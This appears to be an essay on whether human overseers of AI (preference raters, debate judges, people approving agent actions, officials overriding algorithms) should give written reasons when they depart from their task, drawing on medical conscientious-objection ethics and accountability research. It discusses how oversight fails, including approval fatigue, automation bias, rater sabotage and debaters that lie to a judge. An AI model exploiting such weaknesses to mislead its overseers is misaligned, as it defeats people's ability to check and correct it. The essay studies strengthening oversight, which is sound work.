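# Requiring human overseers of AI to give written reasons when they depart from their assigned task

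## What human overseers are asked to do, and the ways they depart from it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what AI systems produce or do, with some power to correct or stop them. An overseer is anyone whose judgements are used to train, check, approve or stop such a system. An overseer's assigned task consists of the instructions they are given and the standard they judge by. For example, an overseer may be asked to pick the answer that better follows the user's request, decide which of two arguments is the honest one, or let software delete files only if the user wanted them deleted.

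Overseers depart from their assigned task for different reasons. Some misunderstand it, and others are tired or in a hurry and click through without checking carefully. Occasionally, an overseer understands the instruction but refuses to follow it because doing so seems wrong or harmful. An overseer might also want to damage the system. A justification rule requires overseers to give a reason, usually in writing, for any of these deviations. A reviewer may then read the reason and decide how to respond.

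Requiring written reasons is appealing because the record of an overseer's judgement is often a single click. The rule's value is harder to establish, because it depends on whether written reasons distinguish a conscientious refusal from a mistake or an attack, how easily people can make them up, and how many real worries go unreported once reporting them has become a chore or a risk.

### Where people sit in AI oversight

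Much of the overseers' work is rating answers. Developers of language models collect human judgements on pairs of answers and train the model towards the ones people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) says that human judgement also enters at every other stage, from curating the data to auditing finished systems and monitoring them in use. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that oversight today ultimately depends on human judgement.

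In a recent study, Shi and colleagues hired 416 raters through Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. When raters first saw a shortlist of answers from Sonnet, they got worse at catching its mistakes. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6% with the shortlist and 36.7% without it. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so ordinary rating work probably has fewer of them. Still, wrong labels on hard safety questions are not unusual. The accuracy figures also don't show whether raters who answered wrongly had tried, because the platform stored only an answer, a confidence level and the time taken.

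So far, people judge AI debates mostly in research. In a debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a person decides who won. Debate is meant to help people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided, a goal researchers call scalable oversight.

Other overseers approve or stop actions. AI agents, which carry out work in many steps with little direction, pause and ask the user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this role to three older ones: the operator in aviation who must prevent harm, the person in debates on autonomous weapons who must authorise a grave action, and the person in machine learning whose responses become training data. A single click on "approve" can now serve all three roles. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another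 stop paying close attention. Fatigued users click "approve", so their low effort looks like agreement with the agent, and a rule that requires reasons only for disagreement does not cover it.

Public agencies rely on overseers too, for instance judges who see a risk score before sentencing. Where the default is to follow the machine, rejecting its recommendation is a deviation called an override. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress the human's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for the human's part to be "meaningful". Green concluded from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that when they do depart from an algorithm's advice, they typically do so at the wrong times. An exception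 in the survey was the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green's proposed remedy also involves written justification, but the agency would write it before adopting an algorithm, and the public would have to approve it.

### Debate and amplification assume a willing overseer

Debate depends heavily on one person's judgement. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe it as a game in which the judge reads the transcript and picks as winner the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the debaters only for winning. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie. If so, the judge can reach correct answers to questions far beyond their own knowledge. Irving and Askell suspect that there is a threshold of judging ability above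 which debate would amplify the judge's reasoning and below which it would amplify their biases, but they present this as an intuition that might be wrong.

The researchers' questions about judges all concern ability: how good people are without training, whether practice helps, whether skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether teams do better. One of their informal trials shows why they cared. Two debaters argued a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected an easy mistake. For the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions.

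Iterated amplification, from which debate descends, has people break a hard question into a tree of easier ones and trains models to be consistent with the breakdown. Each person is supposed to answer the sub-question they are given, but someone might instead send up a message that whoever asked the top question urgently needs to know something else. That message could be the most valuable one in the tree, or it could be worthless. People higher up pass on what seems to them worth passing on, so persuasive messages travel furthest, whether or not they are true, even if everyone involved means well.

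According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate treat the task as a computation that occasionally asks a human for a judgement, and they define correctness by those judgements. They model the human as a function that takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness. Because the human's answers define what is correct, there is no separate standard from which the human could deviate. The paper drops this idealisation and instead uses the rate at which a check passes a false claim and the rate at which the person carries out the check wrongly. Other recent theory still depends on assumptions about human judgement. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is provably optimal, in a technical sense, unless one assumes more structure in the judgements people give.

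Another way to relax the assumption is to suppose that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, without anyone having to know which ones. The debater who attacks a claim may then rewrite the human's answers on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If the debaters have unlimited ability, the claim survives only if some argument for it withstands every such rewriting. The choice of μ matters a great deal, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, and a person who is reliable on ordinary questions could be wrong on most of those.

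Since the attacker may pick the worst possible set, a bound like this covers deliberate wrong answers as well as slips, provided they are rare enough. It also covers principled objections. A protocol that can tolerate a few saboteurs can also tolerate a few people who have noticed that the instruction is dangerous. Their warning is then lost among the other errors, though a stated reason might preserve it.

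Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have written at length about how human supervision fails, again mostly as a matter of ability. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an AI on human approval for such tasks leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. The list does not include unwillingness to do the job, although contested values come close, since a rater who thinks the instruction serves the wrong values has a motive to object. Experts also make honest errors. *Confirmation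 bias* (2025) suggests that even highly trained judges may start out believing that the model in front of them is competent, because they assume nobody would otherwise pay for an evaluation.

In one online exchange, a critic complained that schemes like debate presuppose participants who want the truth. A defender replied that the debaters don't need that goal, because the game is meant to reward honesty. The defender granted that the judge does need it, but saw nothing terrible in assuming so. The critic accepted this assumption for human judges but still objected to it for AI judges.

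That concession seems fair for a volunteer in a research study but rather generous for someone with a quota. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU watchdog, does not make it. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists "fitting intentions" among the things that organisations wrongly take for granted in human operators. It gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally required to review the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume, so the check could fail without malice.

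### Four raters, one label

Suppose a rater is told to pick whichever answer better follows the user's request. The user wants a dosing table for a child's fever medicine, with no warnings or extra text. Answer A is just the table, but its dose is dangerously high. Answer B gives a safe dose in a paragraph and suggests asking a pharmacist. Under the instruction, the rater should pick A, but picks B instead.

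The label may be a principled objection, if the rater saw all of this but refused to call a dangerous answer the better one, knowing that the label goes into training. It may be an error, if the rater half-remembered the instruction as "pick the more helpful answer" or mixed up the two columns on the screen. It may be low effort, if the rater is paid by the item, read neither answer and clicked at random, which gives B half the time. Or it may be sabotage, if the rater wants a model that disregards what users ask for and looks for pairs like this one, where there is a respectable excuse for the wrong label.

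In each case the database records B over A and training uses that entry in the same way, but the sensible response differs. An objection is a reason to rewrite the instruction and to alert someone to answer A. An error calls for clearer wording or more training for the overseer. The clicker's other labels should be discarded, including the half that match the instruction by chance and so show no deviation. After sabotage, the developer has to review all of that person's work.

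There is some direct evidence that a few written words can help with this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) examined the causes of 161 wrong judgements, out of 953, by people judging AI debates or "consultancies", in which a single model argues for one answer. In 3% of the wrong consultancy judgements and 4% of the wrong debate judgements, the judge's explanation supported one answer but the judge had clicked the other, a mismatch that the label alone could not have revealed. Inattention, such as misreading the debate or missing key evidence, was much more common, at 11% and 25% respectively. But these judges had no obvious motive to misreport their own thinking, so the finding applies to cooperative raters who click the wrong answer by mistake. It is little evidence about raters who have a bonus to protect, and even less about saboteurs.

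Real cases also combine these kinds of departure. The same rater, skimming at the end of a ten-hour shift, might notice the number in A's table, become alarmed and mark B without checking whether B's dose is any better. The rater is sincerely concerned but does the work carelessly. Sometimes overseers also receive conflicting instructions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser who overrode the algorithm anyway was acting within the official rules but against the manager's instructions.

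Asking the rater "why?" raises a further difficulty because the question has more than one kind of answer. The cause of the click is whatever produced it. A supporting reason is a fact that favours B whether or not anyone had it in mind, in this case that A's dose is dangerous. A rationalisation is a reason found afterwards for an act that had another cause. If the random clicker is shown the two answers again an hour later and asked for a justification, they may well spot the dose within seconds and write it down. Their sentence would describe the answers correctly but would not explain the click. The saboteur can write the same sentence as a deliberate cover, and the confused rater may come to believe that the dose was their reason.

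How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to know, as it does in the philosophical debate about conscientious objectors. A rationalisation is nearly as useful as a sincere report for judging whether A is dangerous. But if the reviewer wants to know what sort of rater produced the label, the written reason helps only to the extent that objectors get such reasons accepted more often than other raters do.

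### The choices inside a justification rule

"Overseers must give reasons" leaves most of the rule unwritten. Whoever drafts one has to settle at least the following.

- Which deviations trigger it. Raters can declare a deviation themselves, or software can flag a label that disagrees with other raters, a known answer or a machine's recommendation. Self-declaration reaches objectors and hardly anyone else: the confused rater does not know there is anything to declare, and the clicker and the saboteur will keep quiet.
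- Whether the reason comes before or after the act. For the drug-dose label, writing first costs a minute. For someone trying to stop an agent that is halfway through a bank transfer, the minute may be the whole harm.
- Free text or a menu. A menu is quick to fill in and easy to count, and it also shows a random clicker what an acceptable reason looks like. Free text takes longer and can carry something that nobody foresaw when they wrote the menu.
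- Who reads it. The reader could be the manager who sets the rater's pay, a separate safety team, another AI model, or nobody unless something goes wrong.
- What follows. The deviation may stand until someone reviews it, or count for nothing until someone approves it. A bad reason might cost the rater money, or only prompt a follow-up question.
- What an empty box does. The system can accept the deviation and log the silence, or pass it to a reviewer, or refuse to proceed. If it refuses, the overseer has lost the power to deviate without explanation, and in an emergency that may amount to losing the power to stop the machine.

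The EU's AI Act protects the power to depart from a machine's output but does not address most of these choices. Its oversight rules cover systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must reach its user in a form that lets overseers decide not to use it, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, or bring it to a safe halt through a stop button or similar procedure. The article neither requires overseers to give a reason nor forbids employers to ask for one. Its only extra requirement for a particular decision applies to acting on an output, not departing from it. Where a system identifies people remotely by faces or other biometric traits, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

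These duties are not yet binding. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the supporting technical standards and national authorities were running late. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I.

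## The case for demanding reasons and judging them

Under the strictest justification rule, an overseer must do the task as assigned unless a reviewer accepts their reason for deviating. Philosophers have developed this position most fully for medicine, in a long dispute over doctors, nurses and pharmacists who refuse on grounds of conscience to provide a legal treatment. McConnell (2020) reports in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* that authorities in Britain and the United States excuse such objectors without asking for their reasons, while Sweden makes no provision for them.

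*Refusals to Provide Anesthesia for Abortion Care* (Nieb, Watson and Burgart, 2026) describes a refusal that nobody examined. During an abortion at an American hospital, the patient had a severe allergic reaction under anaesthesia. The anaesthesiologist in the room called for help, but the on-call colleague refused to come because the procedure was an abortion. When the obstetrician complained, the department's leaders dismissed the complaint, saying that the colleague didn't do such cases.

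### Why the objector carries the burden

The argument for review has five steps.

1. People who take on a role owe the work that comes with it.
2. An objector asks to be let off some of that work, at a cost to somebody else.
3. Some of these requests are bad ones, because the objector is insincere, has the facts wrong or acts on prejudice.
4. From the outside a bad refusal looks just like a good one, so telling them apart means looking at the reasons.
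5. The objector should therefore have to state those reasons, and someone with the power to say no should judge them.

The case begins with *An obligation to provide abortion services* (Meyers and Woods, 1996), which argues that doctors owe their patients every socially sanctioned service, so a doctor who wants to be excused must justify the exemption. But McConnell notes that some ethicists think this duty is so weak that a doctor's own moral judgement can override it, while others think it is so strong that no reason could. On either view, a reviewer has no need to judge the doctor's reasons.

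Conscientious refusals can place a large burden on other people. About 70% of Italian gynaecologists object to abortion, according to *Two Concepts of Conscience and their Implications for Conscience-Based Refusal in Healthcare* (2016). Żuradzki (2024), in *Conscientious Objection in Healthcare*, reports that refusals left parts of Poland with no official abortion provider even before a 2020 court ruling struck down severe fetal impairment as a legal ground. Almost all legal abortions there had been performed on that ground.

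The standard example of bad requests for conscience exemptions comes from a public hospital in California. *Justification for Conscience Exemptions in Health Care*, by Kantymir and McLeod, takes the example from Meyers and Woods. The hospital had a legal duty to provide abortions to women in the county jail and to women who could not make their own medical decisions. Every obstetrician on the staff signed a declaration of moral, ethical or religious objection, which was all that state law required. Some objected mainly because abortions paid badly or because they found second-trimester abortions ugly.

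The fourth step is the hardest to avoid. Card (2017), in *The Inevitability of Assessing Reasons in Debates about Conscientious Objection in Medicine*, argues that defenders of rival views must accept it too. Anyone who wants to reject an objection because it is based on discrimination or a factual mistake has to find out what it is based on.

This does not yet establish the conclusion, because a reviewer could wait for a complaint before examining anyone's reasons. The philosopher Alida Liberman holds that objectors need not publicly defend their reasons, and seems to expect courts to examine them in a dispute. McConnell replies that patients rarely go to court, so most bad refusals would go unexamined. Żuradzki would accept review before or after the refusal. McConnell admits that a standing system of review costs money and that nobody has weighed the cost against the benefit.

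### Three tests for a stated reason

In *Conscientious Objection?*, Meyers and Woods (2007) propose testing whether an objection is genuine. The objector has to show that the refusal comes from moral or religious beliefs central to their values, and that doing the work would seriously threaten those beliefs. Nobody else has to find the beliefs persuasive. They would leave the decision to a board like those that grant exemptions from military service, with members from different ethnic and religious backgrounds, several professions and the local community.

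This would have caught the Californian obstetricians who disliked the pay, if the board could discover their motive. But as Kantymir and McLeod point out, a doctor could easily pass while refusing to give children the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the sincere belief that it causes autism. The *British Medical Journal* has declared the research behind that belief fraudulent.

Card (2014), in *Reasonability and Conscientious Objection in Medicine*, requires the objection to be reasonable as well. On McConnell's account of the criteria, the objector must genuinely hold the moral belief behind the refusal, and the grounds must agree with the relevant medical and scientific evidence. If both conditions are met, the board weighs the circumstances. It counts against the objector if the refusal would cause needless or unjustified harm, delay urgent care, discriminate, or appear purely self-interested,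 but none of these automatically defeats the objection. The vaccine doctor fails the evidence requirement. The delay to urgent care would count heavily against the anaesthesiologist who would not come to an emergency.

Kantymir and McLeod were responding to Card's earlier papers, which did not define "reasonable". They took the word to mean that the objector's belief must be at least as likely to be true as the beliefs behind the standard treatment, and they thought this was too strict. A doctor who thinks a fetus is a person may be unable to prove it to a panel, yet may willingly and politely send patients to a colleague. Kantymir and McLeod would therefore let an objector show either that the objection is reasonable in this sense, or that it is genuine and meets three further conditions: patients still get respectful and timely care, the factual beliefs behind the objection are not baseless,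 and the moral or religious beliefs are not discriminatory. Anyone affected could appeal against the panel's decision.

### The same tests applied to a rater

The case for review applies fairly easily to the rater who went against the instruction and picked B, the safe dose of fever medicine. The rater accepted the task and the pay, and the label will help to shape a model that many people use. Somebody has to ask for the rater's reason and check it, because if raters may replace the standard whenever they see fit, a saboteur has the same freedom as a conscientious colleague.

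Suppose software flags the label and the rater has to explain it. The principled objector, the random clicker and the saboteur all write that A's dose could kill a child, while the confused rater honestly writes that B seemed more helpful. A fifth rater might object sincerely but be wrong, because A's dose was fine and the rater read the row for ten-year-olds as the row for babies. The table applies the three tests, originally designed for health workers, to these five people.

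| Why the rater picked B | Meyers and Woods | Card | Kantymir and McLeod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled objection, facts right | Passes if the conviction is deep enough | Passes on the same condition | Passes |
| Principled objection, facts wrong | Passes if the conviction is deep enough | Fails | Fails |
| Error about the instruction | Fails, as no conviction was involved | Fails | Fails |
| Low effort, reason found afterwards | Fails only if other evidence exposes it | Fails only if other evidence exposes it | Passes |
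| Sabotage, true fact used as cover | Fails only if other evidence exposes it | Fails only if other evidence exposes it | Passes |

Card's check on the facts catches the misread table, which the genuineness test lets through. But it doesn't catch the clicker or the saboteur, because the fact they cite is true. To catch them, the reviewer has to establish whether the dose really motivated the rater, and the written sentence alone may not show this. How well readers can detect an insincere reason from its wording is an empirical question. Other evidence, such as the seconds spent on the pair or the rater's labels on similar pairs, might help more.

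Kantymir and McLeod don't require the reviewer to examine motives if the reason is good enough. That seems right for this one label, since B is the safer answer no matter who chose it or why. But accepting the reason without examining motives would be a poor basis for trusting the same person's next thousand labels.

The genuineness test fits raters badly for another reason. Meyers and Woods had in mind convictions that shape a person's life, and a board can look for signs of those. But almost everyone believes it is wrong to poison a child, so that belief does not distinguish the objector from the clicker. A saboteur who sincerely thinks that building AI is evil might also pass simply by saying so.

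### How good the reason has to be

Marsh argues in *Conscientious Refusals and Reason-Giving* that any standard defenders of review set for how good a reason must be will be either too hard or too easy to meet.

To show how convincing a committee could be too hard, Marsh borrows a standard from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. By this standard, an argument succeeds only if, under ideal conditions, it would persuade an audience of neutral agnostics while an able opponent argued the other side. Van Inwagen thinks no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion does this. A Catholic doctor who refuses to perform abortions because she believes that embryos have souls would have to convince the committee that souls exist. Asking her to show only that they probably exist hardly helps, because philosophers fail to persuade each other of that too. Marsh asks why anyone should hold the hearing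 if nobody can pass.

A more relaxed theory of justification, such as Michael Huemer's, would make the standard too easy to meet, and nearly every objection would pass. Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, and nothing defeats it, the person has at least some justification for believing it. The doctor could then say that embryos seem to her to have souls and that no one on the committee can refute it. She could also say that she trusts the testimony of her church, which some epistemologists would accept as a reason.

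In a passage McConnell quotes, Card replies that the board should ask for evidence without judging whether the claim is true. Courts do this when they decide a claim on the preponderance of the evidence, which means that more of the evidence favours the claim than opposes it. McConnell takes this to allow several conflicting positions to count as reasonable. That is hard to reconcile with a preponderance standard, because most of the evidence cannot favour both sides of a question. McConnell objects instead that Card never explains why the standard should be set at that level.

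The reply works for the vaccine doctor but much less well for the doctor who believes in souls, because no body of evidence bears on that belief the way clinical data bear on vaccines. Overseers' objections differ in the same way. A pharmacist could check the claim about A's dose in a minute, so Marsh's dilemma has little force there. It has full force if a rater refuses to reward answers that flatter lonely users because the rater sees flattery as a kind of contempt. Marsh also doubts that medical professionals, who are not trained philosophers, could meet a demanding standard of argument, and people paid per label are unlikely to do better.

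Even so, Marsh concedes that requiring reasons might be worthwhile. Many moral beliefs begin as gut reactions, with the arguments added later, and having to defend a refusal to a critical audience may expose a bias. A demanding standard would also reduce the number of refusals, which matters where so many doctors refuse that patients go without care. Marsh tentatively suggests a demanding standard in such places and a lenient one elsewhere. A Chilean interview study, *Conscientious objection as structural violence in the voluntary termination of pregnancy*, offers some support for the expected drop, since its participants thought there would probably be fewer objectors if people had to explain themselves. But that was their opinion, and a drop could mean that sincere objectors had given up along with insincere ones.

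### Whether a tribunal can tell who is sincere

Cowley, in *Conscientious objection and healthcare in the UK*, argues that doctors who object to abortion should not have to face a tribunal, whether it judges their sincerity or their reasons. Cowley claims that nothing could count as evidence of sincerity. Giubilini (2015), in *Conscientious objection and medical tribunals*, gives Cowley's example of a doctor whose churchgoing every Sunday does not show that her refusal comes from her faith. Giubilini agrees, though for different reasons.

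Yet Giubilini also mentions Italian doctors who register as objectors in public hospitals and perform illegal abortions in private clinics. If a tribunal learned of this, it would have excellent evidence that the objection was false. So insincerity can be proved even if sincerity can't, and Żuradzki accordingly counts a doctor's objection as authentic unless there is plausible evidence that it isn't. But Giubilini says such doctors are extremely hard to find. Rating platforms may have an advantage because they can keep every label. If a rater claims to have been alarmed by A's dose but chose the overdose in ten similar pairs that week, those labels would be similar evidence of insincerity.

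Cowley also expects tribunals to catch too few false objectors to justify their cost. Żuradzki answers that this depends on the country. In Poland, where performing abortions can displease a doctor's superiors and doesn't help the doctor's career, false claims may well be common, although the evidence is circumstantial.

Card (2016), in *In defence of medical tribunals and the reasonability standard for conscientious objection*, replies that Cowley generalizes from Britain, which has had unusually little political conflict over its abortion law, and assumes that patients can always find a willing doctor. Card wants medicine to copy the way the United States grants objector status to members of its armed forces. According to Żuradzki, 425 people applied for that status between 2002 and 2006, and 224 received it. Boards can evidently hear such cases and turn many of them down, but we can't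 tell from these figures whether they turned down the right ones.

British history suggests that the treatment of conscientious objectors depends heavily on who sits on the tribunal. *Two Concepts of Conscience* cites historians who describe most First World War tribunals as hostile to objectors and those of the Second as more balanced. A more recent paper, *Harmonizing conscience claims and patient access to assisted death*, says that ethicists have proposed criteria for acceptable objections, but that sound procedures for applying them still need work.

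### Sincere reasons that are still bad

Card's boards also judge the content of a reason, so they do not depend entirely on reading motives. Cowley doubts that they can judge content either, because talk of truth and evidence suits the empirical sciences much better than moral questions. Card answers that where evidence cannot settle the matter, a board can ask whether other people can understand the reason and whether it is arbitrary. The claim that a fertilised egg has full moral standing passes, since people can understand it whether or not they believe it.

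McConnell thinks Card's criteria allow far too many objections. A doctor might sincerely believe it is wrong to treat patients of other races, and therefore withhold pain relief. Her belief contradicts no data, because medical science shows which drugs relieve pain, not who deserves them. Her refusal is discriminatory and harmful, but under the criteria the board would only weigh those facts against the harm to her conscience. It could decide in her favour in a society where most people shared her prejudice or did not care. The requirement that a belief be intelligible would not rule out her objection either, since people can understand a racist belief while rejecting it.

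Card sets a stricter standard in *Reasons, reasonability and establishing conscientious objector status in medicine*. As McConnell reads it, the paper requires objectors to offer what the political philosopher John Rawls called public reasons, which all reasonable citizens could endorse. This excludes the racist doctor along with nearly every other objector. Reasonable people disagree about how late in pregnancy abortion should be legal, so neither an objector nor a government could give a public reason for a particular limit.

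McConnell proposes judging objections by the minimum standard that a decent health professional must meet. Beliefs that are false, discriminatory or at odds with the purpose of health care would disqualify an objection outright. This looks like the most workable version of the test, provided people broadly agree on what health care is for.

### How overseers differ from doctors

Raters do not belong to a comparable profession. The developer writes the standard, and a rater's objection may be that the standard is wrong. A reviewer who judges objections by the developer's instructions will reject the complaints that most deserve attention. The reviewer may also work for the developer. Raters have a weaker duty to explain themselves, too. Żuradzki argues that doctors owe an explanation partly because they chose their profession, hold a monopoly over its services, and receive status and a state-funded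 education in return. Little of this applies to someone who labels answers at home for a few pence each.

The number of cases is another difficulty. A doctor can object to a whole type of procedure, and in Poland may do so with a single notice to the employer, but raters deviate one item at a time. If one in a hundred of the judgements in the study by Shi and colleagues had needed a hearing, a board would have had to hear about 356 cases.

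Some differences between doctors and raters strengthen the argument for review. Objecting doctors mostly step aside and leave the work to a colleague, whereas the rater who marks B adds their own judgement to the training data. The debate over doctors is also about people who want easier work, better pay or a superior's approval, not people who took the job to do damage. A board that can catch a lazy doctor may not catch a saboteur with a prepared story.

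The biggest difference is the purpose of the objection. McConnell observes that conscientious objectors in medicine typically want an exemption for themselves and accept that the rule will stay as it is. Kantymir and McLeod, however, want health care to learn from refusals, and would let a panel lobby for a change in practice if it finds an objection convincing. For an overseer, such a change is a large part of the reason to object. If A's dose is dangerous, excusing one rater from preferring it solves very little, because the model may go on giving that dose to parents.

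An objection that is also evidence about the AI system calls for a lower standard of proof. A one-in-ten chance that the dose in answer A would kill a child is reason enough to call a pharmacist, though it may be fair to require a doctor to prove her objection by a preponderance of the evidence before releasing her from a duty. Marsh's suggestion of demanding stronger proof where refusals are common could backfire, because a sudden cluster of deviations on one set of questions may mean that the instruction is faulty. The rater's honesty also matters less, because a saboteur might cite a real overdose as cover. The reviewer could discard the label, investigate the rater and still have answer A checked the same day.

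## The case for demanding reasons even if nobody judges them

Reviewing written reasons is expensive, and a reviewer often cannot tell from one sentence why an overseer made a particular choice. Requiring reasons could still be worthwhile if writing them changes the overseers themselves, even if the reasons are poor evidence and most go unread. Having to write a reason might make overseers think harder, remove the incentive to skip the work, or commit them to a general rule that they must follow in later cases. Most of the research behind these claims comes from outside AI oversight.

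### Expecting to explain

Psychologists use the term "accountability" when they study how having to give reasons affects thinking. In their review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock define it as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others (quoted in Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen, 2017). Under this definition, a person can be accountable even if nobody reads the justification, as long as they think somebody might.

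Expecting to have to give reasons does not reliably improve judgement. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountable people gave more realistic probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which they became defensive or spent more on choices that were already failing. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn they must explain themselves before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how the person reached the judgement and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

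A rater comes close to these conditions if the platform announces at the start of a shift that a stranger may ask about any label. But raters usually learn a good deal from their instructions about what their audience wants, and people who know their audience's views tend to shift their own views towards them. In a simulated meeting with advertising staff, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead people to stress information acceptable to those they answered to, which was not always the most accurate. A rater under the same pressure might choose the dangerous dosing table and drop the objection.

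Thinking harder can also make a judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grades of a student named Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant details, for example that Robert played tennis a few times a month. These details moved predictions towards the average, and the effect was stronger among students who expected to justify their predictions. Those students used more of the information but were no better at telling which parts mattered. A rater who must defend a choice between A and B might likewise give weight to tone and layout when only the dose should count.

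### Accountability and automation bias

The most relevant experiments for overseers concern automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's prompts instead of checking. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Skitka's *Automation* measured how common these errors are when nobody has to justify anything. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions on six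 other events, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to more of the 100 events.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students again worked on a simulated flight with an imperfect aid, and the experimenters varied whether the students had to answer for their performance and for which aspect of it. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The researchers traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to not considering other information and partly to believing that the aid had better judgement.

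This is fairly good evidence that accountability can make people check a machine more carefully. However, the students had reliable instruments to check against, which someone judging an AI system's plan often lacks. The effect may also be weaker among professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a similar test with trained pilots in airline-style cockpits, where imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful to begin with. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent as their partner, and half expected to have to justify their strategy. Those who expected this took longer and shared more with the agent, which shows a change in behaviour but not necessarily better judgement.

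In both kinds of automation bias, people fail to depart from the machine when they should. A rule that demands reasons only for overrides does not cover these failures, or those of fatigued users who click "approve". It also gives people another motive to agree with the machine. The students in the 2000 experiment had to answer for all their work, including when they followed the aid. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence for a rule under which overseers may have to explain any judgement, including approvals, than for one that covers only overrides.

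### Making a fake answer as costly as an honest one

A justification rule might also reduce low effort by changing what it costs. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, recommend designing a task so that doing it honestly takes no more effort than faking it believably. The logic is easy to write down. Let *h* be the cost to the worker of an honest answer, *f* the cost of a believable fake, *w* the payment, and *p* the chance, in the worker's estimation, of losing the payment for a fake. Faking is worthwhile when

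*f* + *pw* < *h*.

If *f* is at least as large as *h*, the worker never gains by faking, even when *p* is zero because nobody reads the answers. If *f* is a little smaller than *h*, a small risk of losing the payment is enough to make honesty the better choice. Suppose the payment is 5 cents and an honest answer takes effort worth 4 cents. If faking takes effort worth 1 cent, the worker must expect to lose the payment at least 60% of the time before honesty is the better choice. If faking takes effort worth 3.5 cents, 10% is enough.

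An ordinary comment box does not meet this standard. In their first experiment, Kittur and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online tasks, 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article and describe how to improve it. Of the 210 comments, 102 were useless. Some workers wrote "None", and others pasted the same suggestion under every article. The researchers received this much useless work even though they rejected it, and most of it came from a small group.

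In the second experiment, workers had to answer four checkable questions before rating an article. They counted its references, images and sections, and gave four to six keywords summarising it. Useless answers fell from 48.6% to 2.5%, and the median time per article rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. The correlation between workers' ratings and those of experienced Wikipedia administrators rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The questions made faking more laborious but also signalled to workers that someone would check, so the experiment can't separate the effect of *f* from that of *p*.

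Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, argue that this solution has a weakness, because workers can easily tell the checkable questions from the real one. They can count the images properly and still guess the rating. Kutlu and colleagues instead asked people judging whether a web page was relevant to a search to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their answer. The researchers predicted that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer would take at least as much effort as judging honestly, so the requirement would improve the judgements even if nobody looked at the excerpts, and in their own trials it did.

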